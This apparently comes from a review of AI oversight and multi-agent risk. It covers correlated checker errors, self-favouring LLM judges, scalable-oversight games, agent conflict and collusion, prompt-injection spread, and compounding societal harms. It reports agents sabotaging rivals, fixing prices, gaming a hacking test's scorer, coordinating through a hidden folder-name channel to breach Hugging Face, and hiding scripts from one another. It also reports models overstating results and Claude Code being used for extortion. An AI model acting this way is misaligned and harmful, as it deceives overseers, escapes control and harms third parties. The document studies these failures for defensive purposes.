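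Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found some evidence to the contrary. They had twelve models write programs for 224 problems, and the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. Their measure may partly explain this result. On ten tests, two programs that fail exactly the same tests get a score of 3, but a program that fails only one test gets a score of 1 when compared with a program that fails that test and four others. A strong model compared with weaker ones will therefore tend to score low even if all its failures are shared. Goel and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models of similar ability.

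Like the other studies, Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures are far from independent. Combining five programs by majority vote raised the share that were fully correct from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible improvement. Asking for an unconventional solution barely changed which tests a program failed, so a developer can't get an independent second opinion just by rewording the request.

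### Do models go easy on themselves?

Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers, because having people read them all would be too slow and expensive, but a model may favour its own answers.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested whether models favour their own answers, using 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Eight models answered every question, and each then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the others did, and all eight showed this bias, including those whose answers ranked among the weakest. Telling the models which model had written each answer reduced the bias slightly.

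All the judges ranked the same answers, so this method rules out the explanation that some models write better ones. But it compares the judges with one another, not with doctors, so it can't show which judge was right. A model may also rank its own answer highly without recognising it, because it judges answers by the same standards it used to write its own.

Questions with known answers help to show whether a model's preference for its own answers is deserved or biased. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had models compare their own answers with another model's. On maths problems where only one of the two answers was correct, the strongest judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was right 97% of the time when it chose its own. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

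Both figures can be true because the model was seldom wrong. Suppose a judge is right on 95 of 100 disputed problems and votes for its own answer on all of them except one that it got wrong. Then 96% of its votes for itself are correct, but it has missed four of its five mistakes. Its average accuracy would be high, but it would be nearly useless for checking its own work. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges did better if they reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

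A judge might choose its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it, and not because the answer is its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model. When they applied the test to four earlier studies, about half of the apparent cases of bias were no longer statistically significant. On one set of open-ended questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers a 39% chance of being better, only 7 percentage points more than it gave comparable answers by other models. Both causes let bad answers through, but they need different fixes, because hiding who wrote an answer won't help a judge that doesn't understand the question.

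A developer could use a different model as the judge, but that would only partly solve the problem. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. But on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model got 41%.

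Using models from different companies does not guarantee that they will catch each other's mistakes either. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that adding an auditor from another model family did not reduce shared errors. Two models from different families had more similar errors than two models of different sizes from the same family.

Judges also have trouble recognising work better than their own. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking others, this overrated models less accurate than the judge and underrated more accurate ones. A judge that gets a question wrong will mark down a model that gets it right. This is a minor problem on a leaderboard, but a safety problem if people rely on weaker models to supervise stronger ones.

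### Can a weaker model supervise a stronger one?

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let a weaker supervisor check a stronger model's work. One hope is that judging work is easier than producing it, just as a reader can follow a proof they couldn't have found. Another is that the supervisor can get help. In a debate, for example, two strong models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner, so each model can improve its chance of winning by exposing the other's false claims.

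Earlier experiments found that a judge can become more accurate by hearing stronger models argue. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how this result changes with the ability of the judge and the debaters. In their debates, two models argued over three rounds, and the judge could not see the article that contained the answer. On one set of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. This suggests that a good judge might cope with very persuasive debaters. On another set, the ability of judges and debaters made little difference.

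The researchers also had models play three other games, in which one side tried to get away with something and the other tried to stop it. They rated the players with the system used in chess, where a player who is 400 points behind can expect to win about one game in 11. From the results they estimated how often a supervisor would succeed against a model 400 points ahead of it in general ability:

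| Game | The supervisor's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent through discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a malicious change hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other games, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, so the supervisor barely does better than chance. In the other games, a random player would almost never win. Success generally fell further as the gap grew.

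These estimates already assume that the supervisor gets help in stages. It first checks a slightly stronger model, then uses that model to check a stronger one, and so on. Every stage has to succeed, so their chances of success multiply, but each stage is easier than one big step. If one big step has a 30% chance of success and two smaller steps have 60% each, taking two steps raises the chance to 36%. In the games, the best number of stages depended on the task, and using more than one did not always help.

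The percentages are best read as evidence of a trend. They come from curves fitted to the results of models now well out of date, and the "escape" happened in a story narrated by another model. In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often mainly because they were better at writing a backdoor that worked; they were no better at hiding a working one. Engels and colleagues also told the models to misbehave, and a model may behave differently on its own. The researchers note that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, which would remove the main safeguard of a debate.

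Evidence from training is more hopeful, since a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor without copying all its mistakes. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had been prepared for each task. Training raised the larger models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their supervisors' 79.2%. They improved more where they and their supervisors had made different mistakes. However, even the larger models were small, the tasks had known answers, and the experiment gave the larger models no reason to mislead their supervisors.

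Meanwhile the job is becoming more difficult. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Checkers that can be exact

Some tasks don't need a judge of this kind. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* Software could check their proof line by line and reject any step that didn't follow from earlier ones, so the agents could make any number of mistakes along the way without affecting the result.

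A model can safely retry a step until it passes an exact checker, which accepts only correct steps. If the model gets a step right on 30% of its attempts, it has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.7¹⁰). But if the checker also passes 20% of wrong attempts, each attempt has a 30% chance of being correct and a 14% chance of being wrong but passing (0.7 × 0.2). If the model retries until something passes, about a third of the accepted steps will be wrong (0.14 ÷ 0.44). Retrying until a fallible checker approves selects for mistakes the checker misses, which is a serious weakness in agents that run in loops.

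Open-ended research usually has no exact checker. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but the models' write-ups overstated the results. Although a computer can measure how well a training method works, it has no comparable test for whether a report describes the experiments fairly, so a person or another fallible model has to read the report critically.

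Most software falls between these cases. A test can show definitively whether a program works, but only for the input tested. All 27 of the students' programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment passed 200 tests, and 21 of them later failed. This is unsurprising, because a program that fails on one input in 1,000 has an 82% chance of passing 200 random tests (0.999²⁰⁰). A model may also pass the tests without doing the work, and the UK institute caught models cheating in its cyber evaluations.

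A proof checker confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but somebody still has to check that the formal statement is the one people wanted to prove. This is much easier than checking the whole proof, since the statement is usually far shorter.

### When is a fallible checker worth having?

Whether a model checker reduces errors depends partly on how people respond to having one. Suppose a person who reads the 1,000 pieces of work carefully catches 90 of the 100 errors and misses 10. The model checker from the start of this section misses 20. If their misses were independent, the two together would miss only 2. But if the person stops reading because a model has already checked the work, 20 errors get through, twice as many as before anyone added the checker. That is still better than no check at all, but the person now trusts the work more even though it contains more errors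 than when they read it themselves.

A fallible checker is therefore most useful as an addition to existing checks, and for work where a few remaining errors do little damage. A model that reviews a draft report before an editor sees it can save the editor time, and the editor can ignore its false alarms. A checker can also help people decide what to look at first, because if two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Their agreement is much less informative, particularly if both are leading models that share most of their errors.

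The best checker for a given model may not be the most accurate one available. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* compared a single judge with systems in which some models proposed a verdict and another audited it. Accuracy rose by 10 points with the system whose errors overlapped least with the judge's, and by 3 points with the system whose errors overlapped most. The comparison covered only six systems, so the pattern could be partly chance, but it is what we would expect from the arithmetic. To look for a checker whose errors overlap little with the first one's, a developer can take a sample of work with known answers and count how many errors each candidate catches that the first checker missed.

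Such a sample has to resemble the work that matters. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs' failures overlapped even more on extreme inputs, such as the largest number a program had to handle, than on ordinary ones. Two checkers that seem independent on routine cases may therefore fail together on unusual ones, where people most need a second opinion. Approval from several similar models is a weak reason to take an action that nobody can undo, such as deleting a company's only copy of its records.

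## What goes wrong only when several AI systems interact?

A group of AI agents can do harm even if each behaves well on its own. Agents can get in one another's way, fight over a shared resource, or cooperate when they should compete. They can also pass on an attacker's instructions, assume that another agent is looking after safety, or all make the same bad decision at once. Most of the evidence comes from experiments, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents used a secret message board to coordinate their attack on Hugging Face.

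### Why testing each agent alone isn't enough

A safety test shows how an agent responds to the situations its testers chose. In a multi-agent system, where several agents work on one task or act on one another's output, many of the situations an agent faces are created by the other agents. Testers can't easily try all of these situations, because the number of pairs of agents alone grows from 45 with 10 agents to 499,500 with 1,000.

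Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group of AI systems may lack a good property that all its members have, or have a dangerous ability that none of them has. Suppose an operator tells an agent to stop after it has already passed its job to two others. The agent obeys, but the job continues. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) includes the finding that people can misuse models in combination even when each is safe alone.

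Companies have published few tests of how groups of AI systems behave. In August 2026 Anderson found only two examples in the safety documents for new models: some basic tests of Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify group failures by the agents' goals and what people want from the agents. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to work together. In conflict, they have different goals and end up with a worse result than one they could have agreed on. In collusion, they cooperate where people need them to compete, such as in a market.

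To demonstrate miscoordination, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving conventions, where drivers move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, where they move left. A vision model described road scenes to both, and each chose an action. The trained models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), even though each correctly followed the convention it was trained on. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40 (5%). The researchers chose conventions that clash, so the experiment doesn't show how often real vehicles would fail this way.

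Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports the best experiment on conflict. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite a program in a different programming language on a shared machine, and each started with no information about the others. The researchers observed each run for four hours and did 120 runs for each model they tested.

All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of those an agent won by force before backing down.

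A truce between agents doesn't necessarily give users what they asked for. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest to see which programming language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents then abandoned their own users' instructions, so the agents peacefully settled a question that their users should have decided.

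Anthropic tested for collusion by putting three to eight agents in a pricing game. All had the same costs, and each had to maximise its own profit. Buyers choose the cheapest seller in such games, so competition should push prices down towards cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement, because sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price under full competition.

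More capable models should miscoordinate less, since they can communicate and predict one another's actions. But Hammond and colleagues warn that they could make conflict and collusion worse, because they pursue selfish goals more effectively. The truces in Anthropic's experiment suggest that this isn't inevitable. Anderson notes, though, that training agents for a competitive world can go wrong. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents and do business tasks, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds in Vending Bench Arena. These behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

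### How a hostile instruction spreads

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, so it can confuse the two. In an attack called prompt injection, somebody hides a command in an email or web page for an agent to read. If the command tells the agent to copy that text into its own messages, the next agent receives it from an agent it works with instead of from an unknown source. Anderson traces research on such self-copying instructions to 2024.

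An instruction keeps spreading if each agent that obeys it gets more than one other agent, on average, to obey it too. Suppose each affected agent writes to five others and 30% of them obey. Each then affects 1.5 more on average, and the tenth round of messages alone adds about 58 agents (1.5¹⁰). If only 15% obey, the average is 0.75 and the attack dies out after reaching about four agents in all. Making agents moderately more resistant can therefore stop an attack from spreading, even if none of them is immune.

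The damage also depends on what the agents can do. *So, you want to run OpenClaw?*, a guide to a popular open-source agent from the consultancy Thoughtworks, uses programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent that can read and send its owner's email has all three. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, warned in October 2025 that attackers could use the links between agents to spread viruses or disinformation, with knock-on effects that are hard to predict.

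Researchers disagree more about how hard it is to stop harmful ideas from spreading between AI agents than about whether this can happen. Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found the spread easy to limit for now, but suggests their simulation may have missed the kinds of message that would spread in practice. Another 2026 study, by Weckbecker and colleagues, examined hidden associations in text, which would be much harder to filter because no sentence contains an obvious command.

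Agents also have to judge ordinary claims from other agents. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so it could have noticed the contradictions. As the scout lied more often, accuracy stayed near 85% for Mythos 5 but fell to 62% for the Sonnet models.

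### What gets lost when agents divide the work

Making agents more suspicious would create a different problem, because agents on a team also need to believe one another. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had private facts that together favoured the better one. After a discussion, groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running other models did so only 17–36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The groups went wrong when members either didn't mention what only they knew or gave way to the majority.

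Ethical objections can get lost in the same way. Sleight, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of agents on ten business consulting tasks and two software projects. The teams achieved more of the business goal on every task but behaved less ethically. In one case, a bank wanted to increase profits from new loans. The single agent recognised that targeting the most profitable customers would be predatory lending and proposed financial health programmes instead. The team designed a campaign aimed at customers in low-income areas, according to Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026).

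On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business performance and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business performance and 0.35 for ethics. The single agent therefore achieved its higher ethics score partly by giving up most of the profit, and a company that looked only at the business score would choose the team. Agents with narrow jobs, such as calculating financial projections, didn't consider the whole plan. Some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but others ignored these concerns or left them out of later conversations.

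*Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) attributes much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe, and more likely to ignore a problem, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's job. Better models may not solve this. Infobae reports a much smaller ethical gap for Claude Opus 4.5 than for two older models, but Jones found no clear trend. The more capable Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on one task and the smallest on another.

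### When every agent runs on the same model

Models from different companies already share many of their errors, and copies of one model can be even more alike. When Anthropic asked 30 agents to build a game together, 18 independently gave their part of the project the same name. In a separate task where agents could build anything impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program and ran into similar problems.

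AI agents can do more harm when they all make the same mistake at once than when they make mistakes independently. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance per day of deleting a file that it should keep. If they act independently, they delete about one file on a typical day, and somebody can restore it. If they always make the same choice, they delete nothing on 99 days out of 100 and all 100 files on the other day. The average loss is the same, but a company that has prepared to lose one file a day won't be ready to lose 100 at once.

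Anthropic saw something similar when agents had to share a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a turn 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests. People might also flood such a system, so the agents' shared model isn't the only possible cause. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different histories and come from different companies.

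An outside trigger could also affect many copies of a model at once. Anderson gives the example of an AI company whose agents all work in the same code repository. If something in it made one agent misbehave, the others could misbehave too without exchanging any messages. He therefore recommends monitoring agents with a model from a different family.

### What happened outside the laboratory

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum where AI agents post to one another, drew press attention worldwide in early 2026. Many people associated it with OpenClaw, the agent in Thoughtworks' guide, which can connect to its owner's email, calendar and browser. The site seemed to let people watch large numbers of agents interact without a researcher directing them.

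The site Moltbook is poor evidence of what AI agents do by themselves. *Interaction-emergent risks in closed multi-agent systems* (Myers, 2026), a short course project based on 35 papers about Moltbook, describes the site's population as a mixture of humans and agents and acknowledges "bot-farm contamination". A bot farm is a set of accounts that one operator runs in bulk, so what looks like many agents agreeing may be one person's work. Owners can also tell their agents what to post. Myers still argues that the site reveals harmful patterns of interaction, and that the models' tendency to agree with others makes these patterns worse. To confirm that, researchers would need to know who or what wrote each post.

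The Hugging Face incident is much better documented. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and had put each agent in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. But they all used the same internal service to install software. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, from 8 July the agents wrote messages to one another in the names of folders on that service. More than 50 agents found this message board within hours, and about 1,200 eventually used it to exchange over 70,000 messages and files.

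At first, the agents tried to cheat on the test. A security adviser quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* pointed out that about 200 of the exercises were impossible. Within four hours, the agents developed a cheat that worked on every exercise, then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept it, according to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often delegated parts to others.

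By 10 July an agent had found login details for Hugging Face online and shared them on the board. Another agent used them to run its own code on several of the company's servers. Infobae reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 active when agents on the board found a way in.

Interaction clearly made the attack bigger, because one agent's discovery became available to hundreds of others. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that the agents could not have achieved their goals individually. Interaction may also have weakened their restraint, since at least one agent cited its peers' participation as a reason to continue. However, Anderson notes that an agent probably wouldn't have found the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also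 turned off some monitoring and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking requests. The company believes that training agents to take orders from other agents made them more willing to defer to the group.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had only six days at OpenAI's offices for their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the records. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), they noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any.

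Models from outside OpenAI have also coordinated without permission. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity test, had pressured the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. Anderson adds that copies of the model in separate test runs communicated through public code repositories and used accounts that other copies had created. It is less clear how much this coordination contributed to the attempted attack.

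### How developers try to control large teams

In November 2026 Anthropic described how it had contained a team of 1,000 agents. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, explains that the team's job was to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One agent led and 999 helped. The main controls were:

- **Isolation:** each agent had its own sandbox with no internet access, and could reach the model, the shared code and a shared database only through a gateway.
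- **Checks in advance:** a classifier, a program that sorts safe actions from unsafe ones, examined every command and file edit before it ran.
- **Checks afterwards:** a separate monitor reviewed each of the team's actions.

Agents used the shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes, so they had less reason to invent a hidden channel like the secret message board on OpenAI's service. Anthropic also had a practical reason to use separate sandboxes. A single machine ran out of capacity at about 100 agents, and the company had to stop or restart more than half of the runs of that size.

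The team finished in 28.7 hours, which is good evidence that agents can do difficult work under these controls but much weaker evidence that the controls would hold against a team that wanted to escape. Martin calls the project a toy experiment, and its conditions were unusually favourable. All the agents had the same owner and goal, no outsider could send them messages, and software could check their proofs exactly. The task was also known to be possible, because Anthropic's agents had proved the theorem in September. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, started cheating on a test that included impossible exercises.

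A monitor that watches agents one at a time can miss a plan divided among them, as in the Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude. To catch such a plan, it has to consider the agents' actions together.

Developers can also change how a team of agents works. Jones found that two measures brought a team's behaviour back to that of a single agent: making one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, and having a coordinator publish a document of safety requirements. Having agents criticise one another's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. This fits with diffusion of responsibility, because a group chat lets everyone raise a problem but makes nobody responsible for fixing it.

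The right safeguard depends on the setting, especially when the agents serve different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) simulated groups of users who shared something, such as a budget or a food order. In all four environments, groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about them. A team leader and clear priorities helped agents share a budget. For group orders, preventing agents from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than simply trying again.

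TechCentral.ie reported that, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI promised stricter limits on internet access, more isolated sandboxes, closer monitoring of its models' written reasoning, and faster escalation of alerts. These measures address how its agents escaped and how long the company took to respond.

### Are these just ordinary software faults?

Some of these failures are familiar engineering problems. A per-agent limit would have stopped the flood of 2.4 million requests, and separate copies of the program would have prevented the conflict over its language. Albayaydh and colleagues noted that coordination is an old problem for software agents. TechRadar's *Scaling smart* lists remedies developers already use, such as checking incoming data, limiting how many times agents can hand off a task, and using as few agents as possible. According to Infobae, Tsedal Neeley of Harvard Business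 School told CNBC that the problems are mostly managerial.

Newer models have improved on some of these faults, which supports this view. When Anthropic had 80 agents spend 12 hours building a game, those running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few were combined into the finished program. Agents running newer models combined most of their changes. Those running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did this by rarely touching one another's files, while those running Sonnet 5 did it even while sharing files. The games were bad in every case, so better coordination didn't make up for poor judgement about what to build.

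The objection is weaker when agents respond to the remedy. A faulty program doesn't normally try to avoid being shut down, but agents in the fight over the programming language renamed their scripts to hide them from the others. OpenAI unknowingly wiped an earlier message board when it rebuilt its software service in early July, and by 8 July the agents had created another.

Collusion is also hard to treat as a software fault. The agents in the pricing game matched prices using a public list that worked as intended, and hiding prices from sellers would usually mean hiding them from customers too. Most standard remedies also need someone with authority over every agent. A company can limit how often its own agents pass on a task, but it can't impose that limit on a supplier's or competitor's agents.

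## Do the categories of risk make one another worse?

Different kinds of harm can make one another worse even when no AI systems interact. In 2025 a criminal used an AI agent to break into organisations, sort through the stolen files and write threats based on what they contained. Some researchers fear that fraud, disinformation, unemployment and other harms could also compound across whole societies, weakening them until one more shock causes a collapse. That broader risk is still mostly hypothetical. Other researchers expect societies to adapt, partly because one good defence can protect against several harms.

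### Three routes to compounding

Harms compound when they do more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. There are three main routes:

- **A shared cause:** One development makes several harms more likely. A new model that is good at both writing and hacking could increase fraud and break-ins, even if neither affects the other.
- **One harm feeds another:** The first harm raises the chance or the severity of the second. A break-in, for example, gives a fraudster the personal details that make a message convincing.
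- **Strained defences:** Several harms use up the same people, money or trust. A police unit that can handle ten cases a week will cope with six frauds or six break-ins, but if it gets both, two cases have to wait.

The remedies differ. Preventing break-ins will reduce fraud if break-ins feed it, but not if both simply come from the same new model.

Suppose a break-in and a fraud each have a 10% chance of happening to a company in a given year. If they are independent, the chance of both is 1% and the chance of at least one is 19%. Now suppose that a break-in raises the chance of fraud to 30%. The chance of both triples to 3% (0.1 × 0.3), but the chance of at least one is still 19%. Fraud still has a 10% chance in years without a break-in, so the chance of avoiding both stays at 81% (0.9 × 0.9).

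The link therefore matters most when the two harms together are worse than their sum. In this table, each harm costs $1 million if it happens alone:

| | Independent | Linked |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exactly one harm | 18% | 16% |
| Chance of both | 1% | 3% |
| Average yearly loss if both together cost $2 million | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| Average yearly loss if both together cost $10 million | $280,000 | $460,000 |

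The link raises the average loss by 10% when the costs simply add up, and by 64% when both together cost $10 million, perhaps because the company goes bankrupt.

Two harms can coincide because they share a cause, even if neither makes the other worse. Suppose there is an even chance that criminals get a much better model. If they do, fraud and break-ins each have a 20% chance of happening, independently of each other. If they don't, neither happens. Each harm then has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of both is 2%, rather than the 1% it would be if they were unrelated. Someone who knew only that frauds and break-ins often coincide could not tell whether one was contributing to the other.

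### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

An existential catastrophe is one that causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Most writing about AI and existential catastrophe describes a single decisive event, usually caused by a superintelligent system pursuing the wrong goal. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) proposes a second possibility, the "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller harms build up until society can no longer recover from a shock.

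The argument borrows from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, and has four steps. First, AI causes limited disruptions in several places, such as a wave of fraud or the loss of a type of job. Second, the disruptions spread through the links between economic, political and military systems. Third, they reinforce one another. For example, a government that increases surveillance may provoke resistance and respond with more surveillance. Finally, the weakened system crosses a threshold, after which a modest shock can cause a collapse.

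Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040 called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, AI has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and people can no longer tell real evidence from fake. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse, people riot, and years of disinformation make it hard for governments to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail as conditions change. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

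In the decisive version, a single AI system that keeps growing stronger and can reach almost every other system causes the disaster. In the accumulative version, many ordinary AI systems each affect part of society, and nobody can identify the moment when things went wrong. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total does serious damage.

Some steps in the scenario have begun on a small scale, while others are entirely hypothetical:

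| Step | Evidence so far | Scenario only |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Campaigns produce more propaganda with AI, and chatbots shift opinions in experiments | Rational public debate becomes almost impossible |
| Insecurity | Criminals and spies run largely automated break-ins | One attack shuts down grids on three continents |
| Surveillance and rights | Governments in Greece and Poland used spyware on opponents or activists, though this did not depend on AI | AI surveillance is nearly universal |
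| Economic damage | Some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed jobs | Nearly 40% of earlier jobs disappear |
| Mutual reinforcement | Individual cases, mostly in cybercrime | The harms weaken society as a whole |
| Collapse | None | Society cannot recover |

The last two rows distinguish the hypothesis from a list of separate harms, and they have the least evidence. The scenario also illustrates the theory poorly because its trigger, a simultaneous blackout on three continents, would be a catastrophe even for a healthy society. This makes it hard to tell how much of the collapse comes from accumulated damage. A better test would start with a shock that societies survive today, such as a regional blackout, and explain why they could no longer survive it.

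Kasirzadeh considers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed by quickly disrupting economies and supply chains around the world. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread fast, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years.

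The second objection is that the theory is too complex to predict anything. Kasirzadeh answers that the world is complex, and that this is a reason to monitor how harms combine and look for early warnings. That is a sensible research plan, but it doesn't yet make the theory testable, because Kasirzadeh doesn't say where the critical thresholds lie or how to measure the combined risk. Kasirzadeh suggests computer simulations as a next step.

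Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker form of the hypothesis that is easier to defend, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that humanity survives. The practical advice applies to both forms. A central authority might monitor the development of the most advanced AI, while separate bodies monitor particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks that spread between banks.

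*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, describes shorter chains of risks. It divides the dangers into malicious use, races between developers, accidents within organisations, and AI systems that escape control. In one example, competition leads a company to spend less on security, its model leaks, and someone uses the model to do harm. This chain is easier to check than Kasirzadeh's, because researchers can observe a company's security spending and whether anyone steals its models. It also suggests that the two paths are compatible, since small failures could accumulate into a single decisive disaster.

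### Can harms build up for one user?

How risks accumulate is easier to study in individuals than in societies. In their October 2026 paper, Li and colleagues extend their example of the always-sympathetic chatbot to show how sycophancy, loss of privacy and manipulation might reinforce one another. The more often a person returns, the more the chatbot learns about their relationships and insecurities. If it has a hidden goal, such as selling something, it can use that knowledge to steer them.

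Some evidence supports parts of this loop. Language models can infer private facts from ordinary text, and in one study, three weeks of contact with a sycophantic chatbot affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-life social contact. But no study has followed the whole loop, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

They draw on social media research because researchers in that field have studied the same problem for longer. One study found that people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage online were more likely to express it again. The feedback changed what people posted next, even though each post might have broken no rule. People may also be affected differently. Among adolescents, the link between social media use and momentary well-being was positive for some, negative for others and close to zero for the rest.

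Researchers could easily misread such a pattern, as a four-week experiment on chatbot use shows. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the randomly assigned types of chatbot and conversation had no significant effect. Heavy use could therefore have been a cause or a result of their problems. Li and colleagues call the tendency to overlook gradual harms "trajectory neglect".

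### An extortion operation with several kinds of harm

The August 2025 case is better evidence that harms can make one another worse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code against perhaps 17 or more organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

The criminal gave Claude Code a file of preferred methods, with a cover story that the work was authorised security testing. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped collect passwords and move through the victims' networks, and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools. It then extracted records such as bank details and medical information, and organised them by how the criminal could make money from them.

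Claude used the stolen data to tailor the threats. It analysed the victims' finances to choose ransom amounts, and wrote notes that cited their exact financial figures, their number of employees and the regulations they might have broken. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000, usually with a deadline of two or three days. There were plans to sell the data or blackmail people named in it, such as a charity's donors, if a victim refused.

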